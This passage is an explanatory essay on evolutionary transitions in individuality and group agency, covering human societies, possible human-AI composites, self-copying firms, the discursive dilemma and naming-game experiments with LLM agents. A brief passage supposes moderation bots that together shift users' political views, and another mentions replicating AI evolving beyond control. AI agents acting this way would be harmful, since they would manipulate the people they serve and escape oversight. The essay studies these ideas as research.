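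In *Human societal development* (2023), the biologist Yohay Carmel looked for signs of such a transition over the last 12,000 years. He measured three things: the size of societies, the specialisation of their members, and inseparability, which means that members can't survive apart from the whole. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) recounts the steps Carmel identified, from forager bands through farming settlements, cities, kingdoms and empires to, more tentatively, a single global network. Societies have certainly become larger and jobs more specialised. People have also become somewhat inseparable from society, since few in a modern city could feed themselves for a year. However, humans have developed nothing like the division between a queen who breeds and workers who don't.

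Nejad Kourki argues that these trends don't amount to a transition in individuality, because societies lack the kind of reproduction that would make natural selection act on them as wholes. His main argument builds on the work of the biologist Daniel McShea, who distinguished three ways in which selection can favour one thing over another:

- **Persistence.** A microbe that can seal itself in a protective case may outlast its competitors.
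- **Growth.** An aspen that spreads quickly can take over a hillside from slower ones.
- **Reproduction.** An organism may leave more surviving offspring than its rivals do, and the offspring resemble it.

McShea argued that only reproduction builds complex adaptations, because it produces many variants at once, and the more successful ones survive in each generation. Human societies mostly persist and grow instead of reproducing. The Russian Empire, for example, reached the Pacific by absorbing its neighbours, not by producing dozens of smaller states that then competed with each other.

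Nejad Kourki reports that the philosopher Kim Sterelny reached a similar conclusion about the forager societies in which humans spent most of their history. Communities lasted a long time and each competed with only a few others, so selection between them would have been slow. Yet people seem to have adapted quickly to new conditions. It is also hard to say which groups were competing. Bands of a few dozen people exchanged members so freely that they didn't differ much, and the larger groups that shared a language didn't act as units.

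Some defenders of a human transition have responded by changing what counts as the new individual. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod proposed that it is a group of traditions. Hunting large animals, for example, requires traditions for making tools, killing the animal and processing the meat, and each is of little use without the others. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like the traits of an organism than like organisms. If a group of traditions is the individual, people carry it and pass it on, but they aren't its cells.

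The sceptics' case has limits. McShea called his own judgements impressionistic, because a proper test would need figures on how often societies reproduce, grow and die out, and the same figures for organisms that have been through a transition. A looser definition of a transition would also include human society. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection of papers on both sides and describes the field as still largely speculative. But it is reasonable to insist on reproduction, because without it no known process would turn people into well-adapted parts of a society in the way that selection turned cells into parts of a body.

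Even the word "stalled" assumes too much, since it implies that humans were on the way to becoming one organism. In *Major Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) distinguish the formation of a cooperative group from its transformation into an integrated whole, and warn that "not all cooperative groups are en route to major transitions". Meerkats raise each other's young and take turns watching for hawks, but hardly anyone thinks of a meerkat group as an incomplete organism. Human society may likewise be a fairly stable arrangement of cooperating individuals.

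Carmel predicts that a society will gain more control over its members as the transition proceeds, and lose it mainly through sudden collapse. By contrast, Nejad Kourki cites David Graeber and David Wengrow, who argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, were highly organised without the top-down control of later states. If they are right, societies can become more complex without gaining more control over their members, though this doesn't show that modern ones will.

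### Three routes to a human-AI composite

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, agrees that humans are very unlikely to become like ants, but he thinks AI could supply the kind of inheritance that human societies lack. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, he calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces the new component itself, as humans produced AI, instead of joining with an outside partner. Human-AI composites would be evolutionary individuals only if they differed from each other, produced new composites, and passed on their differences. He describes three ways people and AI might approach this.

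**Persistent AI.** AI systems might come to coordinate much of human life and last indefinitely without reproducing. Developers would retrain them, and each version would keep improvements from the last. Rainey thinks present large language models broadly fit this description. Composites of people and AI could vary if different populations relied on different systems, but not if everyone relied on a single global system. But the composites would not reproduce, because people would have children while the same AI persisted. No composite would be the parent of another, so there would be no inheritance at that level. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Selection would then favour people who fitted the system, but he would still regard the humans as the evolving population.

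**Replicating AI.** AI systems might instead copy themselves, with variations that affect how well they spread. The AI and the people would then each vary, reproduce and inherit traits, but the composite would do so only if particular AI lineages also stayed with particular human families, as *Buchnera* bacteria stay with their aphids. This condition is hard to meet because software can move to a new user in seconds. Rainey expects such partnerships to need policing, sanctions or a way of choosing partners.

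It isn't clear how near such a merger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their warning about AI that evolves out of control. Boudry agrees that such AI would be dangerous but thinks they overstate how close it is. Both sides could be right about the danger even if no merger happens, because replicating AI could harm people without ever forming a bond with them, as transmissible cancers harm dogs.

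**Inherited AI.** Each child might receive an AI system derived from those its parents used. This wouldn't require any change to human genes, only a law or custom of copying the parents' systems, including what they have learned, to the child's. The composite would meet all three conditions, because families' systems differ, each birth leads to a new pairing of person and AI, and the new pairing resembles the parents' pairings in both its human and machine parts. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate and points out that parents already pass on devices, subscriptions and settings to their children.

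The difficulty is how long this would take. The bacterial lines that gained as groups and lost as cells went through ten generations in 90 days, whereas ten human generations take more than 250 years. The differences between families' systems would have to survive all that time, and a company that sends the same update to all its customers would erase many of those differences within hours. Selection would also favour the pairings that left the most children, which may not be what anyone wants from the technology. An AI that made its users rich and contented but uninterested in having children would tend to die out. In 2023 Rainey called some transitions of this kind "imminently realizable". A government could perhaps set up the inheritance rule quickly, but the evolution would be slow, and the rule would have to stay in force through many changes of product and government.

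### Firms that copy themselves

Rainey's example of the firm in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* avoids this problem, because firms can multiply much faster than families. Firms already vary and compete, but they don't normally reproduce in the evolutionary sense. AI could change this if a firm's routines, knowledge, training and ways of making decisions were all in software that somebody could copy.

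Suppose a haulage firm in the delivery network puts its pricing, shift patterns and hiring rules into one AI system. An investor installs a copy in another region to start a new firm, which recruits its own drivers and runs much like the original. If the new firm makes money, other investors copy it. The firms vary because each copy picks up local changes. They reproduce whenever somebody installs a copy, and they inherit their routines through the software. Competition could then favour the firms that leave the most copies like themselves. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how far those people comply with the AI's routines.

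A fast-food chain already does something like this when it sends the same manual to every new branch. But the head office usually keeps control of the brand and the methods, so the chain is mostly growing, in McShea's sense, and not producing independent offspring. Such control is probably the main obstacle to Rainey's scenario as well, because a company with a profitable system has good reason to open more branches of its own and very little reason to hand the system to a future competitor. Others might still obtain copies through sales, theft or departing staff. Schönfeldt discusses replicating organisations in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, but acknowledges that it remains unclear how humans and AI lineages could become subject to this sort of evolution.

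If it did happen, the drivers would have less protection than an aphid's bacteria, whose descendants travel inside the aphid's young. A copy of a firm includes none of the original drivers or their children, and hires whoever lives nearby. The firm's lineage could flourish even if every driver was miserable and childless, as long as new people kept applying. Selection among firms might therefore make them very good at using people without aligning the firms' interests with those of the people. In evolutionary terms, the people would be more like a resource the firm needs than parts it reproduces.

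### Rainey's warning about mitochondria

A true merger could also leave people in a weak position. When the archaeon and the bacterium combined, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes and regulates the cell's activity. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, has lost most of its genes and works under the control of the nucleus. Rainey concludes that the lineage that starts a transition won't necessarily control the resulting organism. Selection on a human-AI composite would favour whatever made the composite successful, regardless of which part had invented the other, so people could end up essential but subordinate, as mitochondria are.

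In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg argue that growing dependence between people and AI might produce a single individual on which selection acts. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they imagine people providing reproduction and energy while AI serves as the information centre. They cite as early signs AI's influence on careers, education and the choice of partners, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

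These are signs of influence and dependence, but not evidence that composites reproduce. People have depended on farming for thousands of years, and it has changed their genes, but people and farms haven't merged into one organism. The opening of the article, which Bownds (2025) reproduced on his blog, describes a hypothetical global AI that doesn't replicate but becomes embedded across society and learns from it. Under Rainey's own later analysis, such a system could change human evolution, but it wouldn't form a new individual with the people who use it.

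In the institute's summary, Hochberg calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many of life's transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That stability belongs to the whole, however, so it is little comfort to a person who might become a part. Mitochondria presumably have no welfare, so their history is no evidence of whether a similar position would be good or bad for a human being.

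The mitochondrion also lost its independence more thoroughly than people are likely to lose theirs. Over a very long time, many of its genes moved to the nucleus. The delivery network undergoes a similar change on a small scale when knowledge of the back roads passes from drivers to the routing program and new drivers never learn it. But they could learn it in a few months if they had to, whereas a mitochondrion can't get its genes back. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear that Rainey is setting out how biologists could recognise a transition, not predicting one.

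Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, responds to Rainey and Hochberg, aiming to supplement their work rather than rebut it. Shi distinguishes an evolutionary individual from a cognitive one, whose parts jointly maintain and revise information about the world. At the lowest of Shi's five levels, AI is a tool that a person can put down without changing how they think. At the next three, it organises their information, then takes part in settled routines, then shares records with them that shape what both do next. At the highest level, the person and the AI would maintain memories of events together. The person's recollections would alter the AI's records, and the records would alter what the person later remembered and inferred, across many kinds of task. Being indispensable is not enough to reach this level, since a navigation system can be indispensable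 to a driver and still remain an outside aid. Shi finds that nobody has shown the highest level to exist.

Under Shi's distinction, progress towards one kind of individual is weak evidence of progress towards the other. A firm that copies itself could be an evolutionary individual even if its staff and software shared no memories. A person and an AI could also think together closely and leave no descendants.

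### How people differ from cells

People are not clones, so kinship can't hold them together as it does the cells of a body. People and machines could still merge as unrelated partners, but only if something tied their reproduction together, and nothing currently does.

People also control their own reproduction. Some governments have restricted births, as China did for decades with its one-child policy, but no society has limited breeding to a small caste and made everyone else sterile. For an evolutionary biologist, this is probably the largest difference between a society and an ant colony. This difference matters less to the drivers on the icy evening, because an employer can control someone's working day without influencing how many children they have.

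McShea gave three further reasons for doubt, which Nejad Kourki quotes. First, people belong to overlapping groups, whereas a cell belongs to one organ in one body. A driver may belong to a family, a union and a church, and drive for two firms at once. Second, people specialise mostly through their behaviour, and they can usually reverse it. A driver can retrain as a nurse, whereas a nerve cell can't become a muscle cell. Third, parts tend to become simpler as the whole takes over their functions. Human red blood cells, for example, lose their nucleus as they mature. McShea saw little evidence that people have lost complexity like this.

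Belonging to several groups probably gives people the most practical protection, because one group can help them resist another. A driver's union can oppose the haulage firm, and the driver's family can help them through a strike. This protection weakens if the union, the firm and the family all come to depend on the same system.

All these differences count against calling society an organism, but they don't make a system less likely to override its members' interests, and some may make it more likely. A liver cell has almost no evolutionary interest apart from the body's, so the body has very little to override. People have children, friends and plans outside the system, so it has far more to conflict with. If people ever became as well adapted to a system as liver cells are to a body, much of the conflict would disappear, but that would do little to reassure anyone who values those outside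 interests now.

Firms are the most plausible candidates for wholes that compete and might one day reproduce, but people can leave them. People can't realistically leave global society, but it has no competitors or offspring. No existing human-built system seems both able to evolve as a lineage does and as hard to leave as a body is for its cells. A network of firms could still become uncomfortably hard to leave without being an organism. A driver who quits one haulage firm after refusing to drive on icy roads may find that all the others in the region rank drivers with the same software, and that the refusal is already on record.

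## Whether a group can have goals that none of its members has

A driver who can't find work outside the network has to accept whatever the network does. This counts as the network overriding the driver's interests only if the goal is the network's own, and a sceptic would say that the 24-hour target belongs to the retailers. That objection fails if a group can steer towards something that none of its members wants. Groups do this all the time on the weakest standard for having a goal, but it is much harder to show on stricter standards.

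### Goals as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed an account of purpose that covers machines as well as animals. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the account grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and a target.

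The mechanism is negative feedback, in which the size of the remaining error controls what the system does next. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room cools to 18, the error is two degrees and the heating comes on until the error reaches zero. A torpedo that homes in on a ship works similarly. A clock doesn't qualify, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands don't move towards a final position. Rosenblueth and colleagues also separated active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy for its own response, from passive behaviour. That excludes a marble in a bowl, whose energy comes from the push and from gravity.

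A market price meets the feedback standard. Suppose that at €10 a crate buyers want 1,000 crates of apples but growers offer only 800, an error of 200 crates. Buyers who would otherwise go without offer more, and at €11 buyers want 900 crates and growers offer 900. If frost then ruins part of the crop, the shortage returns and the price rises until the shortage is gone. None of the traders is trying to balance supply and demand, since the buyers want cheap apples and the growers want expensive ones. In this very thin sense, a group can easily have a goal that none of its members has.

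A system can also have a feedback goal and be bad at reaching it. If a machine overshoots and then corrects too strongly, it swings back and forth more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When these patients lift a glass of water, their hands swing more and more until the water spills. Something similar happens when farmers respond to a high pork price by raising more pigs, which all reach the market months later and bring the price down.

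A feedback goal alone doesn't make a system very resourceful. When someone leaves a window open in January, the thermostat can only keep the boiler running. A system that could find new ways around the drivers' resistance would be more of a threat to them, and finding them seems to require something more like beliefs and plans.

### What a group agent needs

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a leading theory of groups that have beliefs and plans in their book *Group Agency* (2011). A group agent, as they use the term, forms its own judgements and aims and acts on them in an organised way. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they treat three conditions as necessary for agency and, together, sufficient. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, states them roughly as follows:

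1. The agent has states that represent how things are, which play the part of beliefs.
2. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which play the part of desires or goals.
3. It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. None of the conditions requires a brain. A firm's accounts and sales forecasts could serve as its beliefs, and its budget and targets could serve as its desires. The firm acts when its staff sign contracts and ship goods.

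The conditions are loose enough that one might stretch them to fit a thermostat. List therefore also uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts something as an agent if treating it as one lets people predict a great deal of its behaviour. This works for a dog, but for a volcano it is better to stick to physics. Many groups fail the test too. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not a group agent, and List doesn't think that workers on strike are one either, since the agents there are still the individual workers. (The union that called the strike may well be.)

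The sceptic can still reply that a firm's forecasts only record what some of its managers think. List and Pettit's best answer draws on a problem about voting.

### Three judges and two questions

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, take an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct would breach a contract of that kind, and not otherwise. The judges vote like this:

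| | Valid contract? | Conduct in breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Judges 1 and 3 find a contract and judges 2 and 3 find a breach, but only judge 3 finds both. If the court votes on liability directly, the defendant wins, but if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, the defendant loses. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group that adopts the majority view on every question risks contradicting itself, so to stay consistent it must sometimes go against most of its members.

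Their second example is more extreme. Three people who own the company they work for are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and they could bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
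| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company decides by the premises, it gives up the pay rise, although all three owners think it shouldn't. Someone then has to find a supplier, set a budget and get the guard fitted. The company now has an aim, in a sense that affects people's wages, and none of its members would have chosen that aim from their own views of the case.

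Groups can also get into this position gradually. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they must decide whether to reduce other spending. A majority may well oppose the reduction, but unless the party is willing to borrow, its earlier votes have already committed it to making one.

### The impossibility theorem

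Majority voting might simply be a bad rule, in which case a better one would remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that a large class of alternatives fails too. They consider a group of at least two people who have to judge at least two basic propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. They ask for a rule that turns any set of individual judgements into group judgements and meets three conditions:

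- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual judgements, provided that each person's own judgements are rational.
- **Anonymity.** The result doesn't change if members swap judgements with each other, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- **Systematicity.** The group's answer on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

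The group's judgements should also be complete (it accepts either each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts). By the theorem, no rule that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces group judgements with all of these properties.

The three judges' votes prove the result for a group of three. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "the conduct was in breach". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the court has to accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it must accept "P and Q", which follows from the first two and contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", because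 it has not accepted the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which it has not accepted either. Similar votes create the same problem in any larger group with an odd number of members. If the number is even, the members can split equally over "P and Q", and the rule must then accept both the proposition and its negation or neither.

The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also rules out two-thirds majorities and even rules that favour the minority. But List and Pettit describe several ways a group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the requirements. Discussion may bring members' views close enough together for majority voting to give consistent results. In particular, if an odd number of members can be lined up so that each proposition's supporters are all on one side and its opponents on the other, majority voting gives the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent.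 A group could also let one person decide, which breaks anonymity, or vote only on the premises, which breaks systematicity. Or it could give up completeness and accept a proposition only when a very large majority supports it. With k questions, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. The three judges have three questions, so a proposition would need the support of more than two-thirds of the judges, which means all three, and in this case they would decide nothing.

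A group may have to hold a view that most of its members reject in order to be consistent. The majority answers in each table contradict each other, so any complete and consistent set of answers must differ from the majority on at least one question. The company can either give up the pay rise against the wishes of all three owners, or keep it and reject a premise that two of them accept.

The theorem proves that such clashes can happen but doesn't establish how often they do. Members who agree about most things will rarely run into one. Systematicity is also easy to question, as List and Pettit acknowledge, because a court has good reason to treat liability differently from the questions it depends on. But a court that gives up systematicity in this way to stay consistent can reach a verdict that most of its judges reject.

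### Firms, states, markets and the delivery network

A large firm meets List's three conditions fairly well. It keeps records of its stock and customers, sets targets, and has procedures for noticing conflicts between departments' plans. If the sales team promises 10,000 bicycles and the factory can make only 6,000, someone will have to resolve the conflict.

States meet the conditions for group agency less evenly. They have statistics, laws and budgets, and they can act with great force, but their parts often work against each other. The United States propped up tobacco prices until 2004 while its health officials warned people not to smoke. List doesn't think disagreement among members rules out group agency, as long as we still need to treat the whole as an agent to explain what it does. On that view, a state could be one agent in a war but several agents on tobacco policy.

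The apple market has a feedback goal but is not a group agent. Its prices reflect a lot of information, so a buyer might learn from a price rise about a frost hundreds of miles away. However, nothing in the market represents a state of affairs to be brought about, and the market itself never acts, although people buy and sell in it. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency, which include authorising and constructing a voice and having a capacity for commitment. A firm's directors can make a promise that binds the firm, but nobody can promise anything on behalf of the apple market. The company that runs a stock exchange can make promises, but it does so as a firm.

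The delivery network falls between the firm and the apple market. The routing program has a map and a traffic forecast, the contracts set a 24-hour target, and the agents and drivers can together act on that target. But these parts belong to different companies, and nothing keeps them consistent. The routing program might treat a bridge as open while the agents that buy van space treat it as closed, and the mismatch could last for weeks because no procedure exists for comparing them. The network therefore has a feedback goal and something like beliefs, but not a settled view of its own. If the companies agreed to let one planning system set routes, prices and shifts for everybody, the network would come much closer to being a group agent.

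### Corporations as artificial creatures

In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argued that people who fear a robot takeover have overlooked the artificial agents they already live with, corporations. He started from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation stores some of its knowledge in databases and memos and most of it in the minds and skills of its staff. It reasons partly through fixed business procedures and partly through its people, when one person has an idea and others check it against the corporation's goals before anybody acts. His "genus" includes governments, unions and churches as well as businesses.

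Kuipers accepted that a tiny corporation is practically the same agent as its founder. He argued that a large one is different because Apple got rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which couldn't have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He compared the struggle among Apple's managers to the activity of neurons that excite and inhibit each other until one signal wins. The example shows that Apple's decisions were not simply those of Jobs, but it doesn't show that Apple made decisions that none of its members wanted, because the chief executive, John Sculley, wanted to remove Jobs as head of the Macintosh division, and the board backed Sculley.

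Kuipers also argued, less convincingly, that corporations have a drive to survive, since those that fail to build up and protect their wealth die out. Competition between firms is unlikely to have produced such a complicated drive, because firms seldom reproduce. Firms also pay their shareholders large dividends, which would be odd if their main aim were to hold on to their wealth. And once a company's sale has become inevitable, a 1986 Delaware ruling requires its board to get the best price for the shareholders, even if the buyer intends to absorb the company and close its offices.

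### The reply that the goals belong to managers, owners or the law

The obvious reply to Kuipers is that a corporation's apparent goals belong to someone else. When a board fights off a takeover, the directors may be trying to keep their seats, even if the company appears to be trying to survive. Because of this possibility, the court in a 1985 case, also in Delaware, required a board resisting a takeover to show that the bid threatened the company.

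The goal of profit could likewise belong to the owners or to the law. Henry Ford, who controlled the Ford Motor Company, wanted to spend its profits on expansion and cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who were minority shareholders, sued for larger dividends. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and that directors may choose the means to that end but not a different end. The company's goal prevailed over the wishes of the man who ran it and owned most of it because other owners wanted it and a court enforced it. The case is therefore what the sceptic would expect, although it looks at first like evidence for Kuipers.

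The law doesn't fully determine a firm's goals, though. Kuipers cites legal scholars who argue that directors may favour employees, customers or the environment if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests. Courts also generally presume that a board acted for the good of the company. Directors therefore have a lot of discretion, and two firms under the same law can pursue quite different goals.

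The reply is probably right about where most corporate goals come from, but a goal's origin matters less than whether the firm would keep pursuing it if the people who now favour it left. People also get many of their goals from parents and teachers, and they keep those goals after the parents and teachers have died.

### Individuals, fictions and redescriptions

Many social scientists accept methodological individualism, the view that explanations of social events should ultimately refer to individuals, their beliefs and aims, and the relations between them. List and Pettit disagree only in part. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarises their position: good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and aims to groups, but group agency has "individualistic" foundations. They don't believe in a group spirit that exists apart from the members. In the pay case, the nine votes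 on the premises and the rule for combining them fully determine what the company does.

They deny that the group's view can be inferred from the members' views on the same question. All three workers would say "no" if asked whether to give up the pay rise, so anyone who predicted the group's decision from their answers would be wrong. An individualist can reply that individuals agreed to the rule and continue to follow it. This seems correct, and it means that individualism, sensibly stated, is compatible with goals that no member has, because the individuals and their rules can together produce such goals.

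A sharper form of the objection is that people can foresee a rule's result and misreport their judgements to change it. Worker 1 thinks the danger is serious but doesn't want to lose the pay rise. If worker 1 says the danger is not serious, the majority on that question disappears and the workers keep the pay rise. Either of the other two could do the same by misreporting a single judgement. The company's decision would then reflect what its members want, and calling it a group view would only hide their manoeuvring. This is harder for judges who have to publish reasons, and for people in a very large organisation who can't foresee what their answers will lead to. So group goals that nobody shares are more likely where members have to be honest or can't foresee the result. Drivers and dispatchers who deal with only one small part of a network often can't foresee it.

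Whether groups are real agents is still disputed. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. The synchronisation account describes two people carrying a sofa very well, but it has more trouble with the safety guard, since none of the workers intended to buy it.

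Fictionalists think that talk of group goals is useful but not literally true. List argues against them that social scientists can't explain what some organisations do without treating them as agents. Economists, for example, model firms as seeking profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the Cold War as a game between two rational players. He adds that if an explanation can't do without a property, we have a provisional reason to believe the property is real, as we do with gravity.

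The weak point is that these models may be convenient rather than indispensable. Economists also use a "representative household" to stand for millions of families, and nobody thinks such a household exists. Cold War historians often explain decisions by what particular leaders and officials believed, which suggests that the decisions can be explained without the two players, though at much greater length. List's argument is stronger for an organisation whose staff have changed many times, because there may be no small set of individuals whose aims could replace the group's.

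The drivers should expect the same response to a strike whether the network has a goal or only behaves in every way as if it had one, so the difference matters little to them in practice. It could matter more to the moral claim. But whether a group could feel anything is a separate question, and Kuipers thought it unlikely that corporations are conscious.

The most damaging objection is that people can redescribe any stable outcome as a goal. If rents in a city stay high for 30 years, somebody will say that the housing system "wants" high rents. If parcels began to take 30 hours and kept taking that long, one could say that 30 hours had been the network's real goal all along. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and admitted that some readers might find this too vague to be useful. Gravity and slope are enough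 to predict that a dammed river will fill the valley and pour over the top, which can look like persistence, and that it will never climb ten metres to reach a steep drop on the other side of a hill. Saying that the river has the goal of reaching the sea adds nothing to this explanation.

### Replacing the members and changing the obstacle

These objections suggest a test with two parts. The first is to replace the members and see whether the group still steers towards the same state. If it doesn't, the goal probably belonged to the people who left. The second is to put a new kind of obstacle in the group's way and have two people predict its response. One uses the supposed goal and the group's abilities, and the other uses the members' aims or some simpler mechanism. Both must predict before the group responds, because almost any response can be made to look purposeful afterwards. If the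 first person does clearly better, the goal is more than a redescription of the group's behaviour.

The apple market easily passes the first part of the test, since its traders change all the time. But supply and demand already predict how it responds to a frost, so that response gives no reason to attribute any goal to the market beyond balancing the two. Ant colonies are a stronger case, because the goal of avoiding predators predicts which way they retreat, while a fixed reaction to losing ants doesn't.

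A well-known human case is the American charity that became the March of Dimes, which Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. An effective vaccine arrived in 1955. If the charity's only goal had been to defeat polio, it would probably have finished the vaccinations and closed. Instead, it turned to birth defects in 1958. This fits the idea that the charity also had a goal of continuing to exist, but it also fits its members' own aims, since staff had jobs to lose and volunteers had friends there. The case doesn't help with the first part of the test either, because Basil O'Connor led the charity both before and after the change.

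A goal that survives a complete change of members may still belong to the members. A bank may remain cautious for a century because it hires cautious people. Its members are then still cautious themselves, though the hiring helps keep the bank that way. A charitable trust can also follow its founder's wishes for centuries after everyone who knew the founder has died. The goal began as one person's, but nobody can now change it by persuading that person, and the trustees may privately think it foolish.

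Suppose that over five years both retailers in the delivery network change their managers, half of the haulage firms go bankrupt and most of the drivers leave, and that the region's largest city then bans vans during the day. If the network's goal is delivery within 24 hours, it should adopt night rounds, cargo bikes and parcel lockers, even at considerable expense. If its real tendency is to keep costs down, delivery times should settle at whatever is cheapest, perhaps 40 hours. One could check these predictions within a few months.

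Suppose that delivery times do return to 24 hours. The sceptic can still say that the retailers want it that way, and the simplest test is to see what happens when they change their minds. If they rewrite the contracts to allow 48 hours and the parcels slow down without trouble, the sceptic was right. But perhaps both retailers would prefer 48 hours, which would save them money, and neither dares to move first for fear of losing customers to the other. Then the network keeps to a target that neither the retailers nor the drivers and haulage firms want for its own sake. An individualist can explain this completely, and well, by the retailers' fear of losing customers. But the drivers still couldn't get the target relaxed by changing any one person's mind. They would need an agreement between the retailers, or a law that applied to both.

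Researchers can't replace a firm's whole staff to find out what its goals are, so evidence from human organisations will usually be as mixed as it is for the March of Dimes. With a group of AI agents, they can replace every member overnight with a fresh copy or a different model, and test the group against the same obstacle a hundred times.

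## What groups of AI agents have done without instruction

Hundreds of AI agents can work towards the same thing without the group having an aim of its own. Somebody may have given them all the same task, or they may be copies of one model, with the same habits from the same training. Evidence of a group aim would be an aim that continues after the task has ended, or after other agents have taken over, and that shared training doesn't explain.

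### Abilities and goals that no member has

A group can gain abilities that its members lack without gaining any new goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals in its discussion of "emergent agency". A termite colony has an emergent capability because it can build a mound and a single termite can't. The report uses Dennett's test for goals, which is whether attributing a goal to a system helps predict its behavior. By that test, the colony could also have the goal of building the mound, even if no single termite does.

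Their example of a goal that might emerge among AI agents is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to keep users engaged or filter out posts they dislike, but together the bots gradually shift users' political views. But this shift could easily be a side effect. It would look more like a goal if some event pushed users' views back and the bots then changed their behaviour in whatever way restored the shift.

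Hammond and colleagues call the subject speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. They cite a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that builds large structures without central control, but the robots' human designers choose the structures.

### The naming game

Researchers use the naming game to study how people come to share arbitrary customs, such as shaking hands. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had AI agents play it. In the main version, each group was made up of 24 copies of one language model. The experimenters paired agents at random, and both agents in a pair picked one of ten letters at the same time. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see the results of their last five games.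 The experimenters told each agent to maximise its own points and didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

The groups settled on a single letter anyway. With three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, at about the same speed, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet. At first most games failed because the agents were guessing. An agent that succeeded usually kept its letter, while one that failed usually switched to its partner's. When one letter got slightly ahead by luck, the agents using it succeeded more often and more agents switched to it, until no other letter was in use.

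Nobody told the agents to agree as a group, or which letter to agree on. But the experimenters rewarded each pair for matching, and one would expect agents that each pursue that reward to settle on a shared letter. In this respect the result resembles the balancing of supply and demand in the apple market.

### A bias that appeared only in groups

The choice of letter is harder to explain. Some letters won far more often than others, although each should win about equally often if the model treats all letters alike. Ashery and colleagues investigated this with a simpler game that used only two letters, Q and M. Single agents that had not yet played any games had no clear preference. Copies of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. Copies of the earlier Llama 3 chose M slightly less than half the time when tested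 alone, and all 40 of their groups also settled on M.

The team traced the bias to the way agents responded to their first few games. When a Llama 3.1 agent plays M against a partner's Q, then plays Q against a partner's M, it has failed with both letters, and it chooses M next 85 percent of the time. In the reverse case, where it plays Q against M and then M against Q, it chooses Q next only 45 percent of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would return to its first letter equally often in both cases. By the third game, these differences add up to a 56 percent preference for M, which the snowball effect then amplifies.

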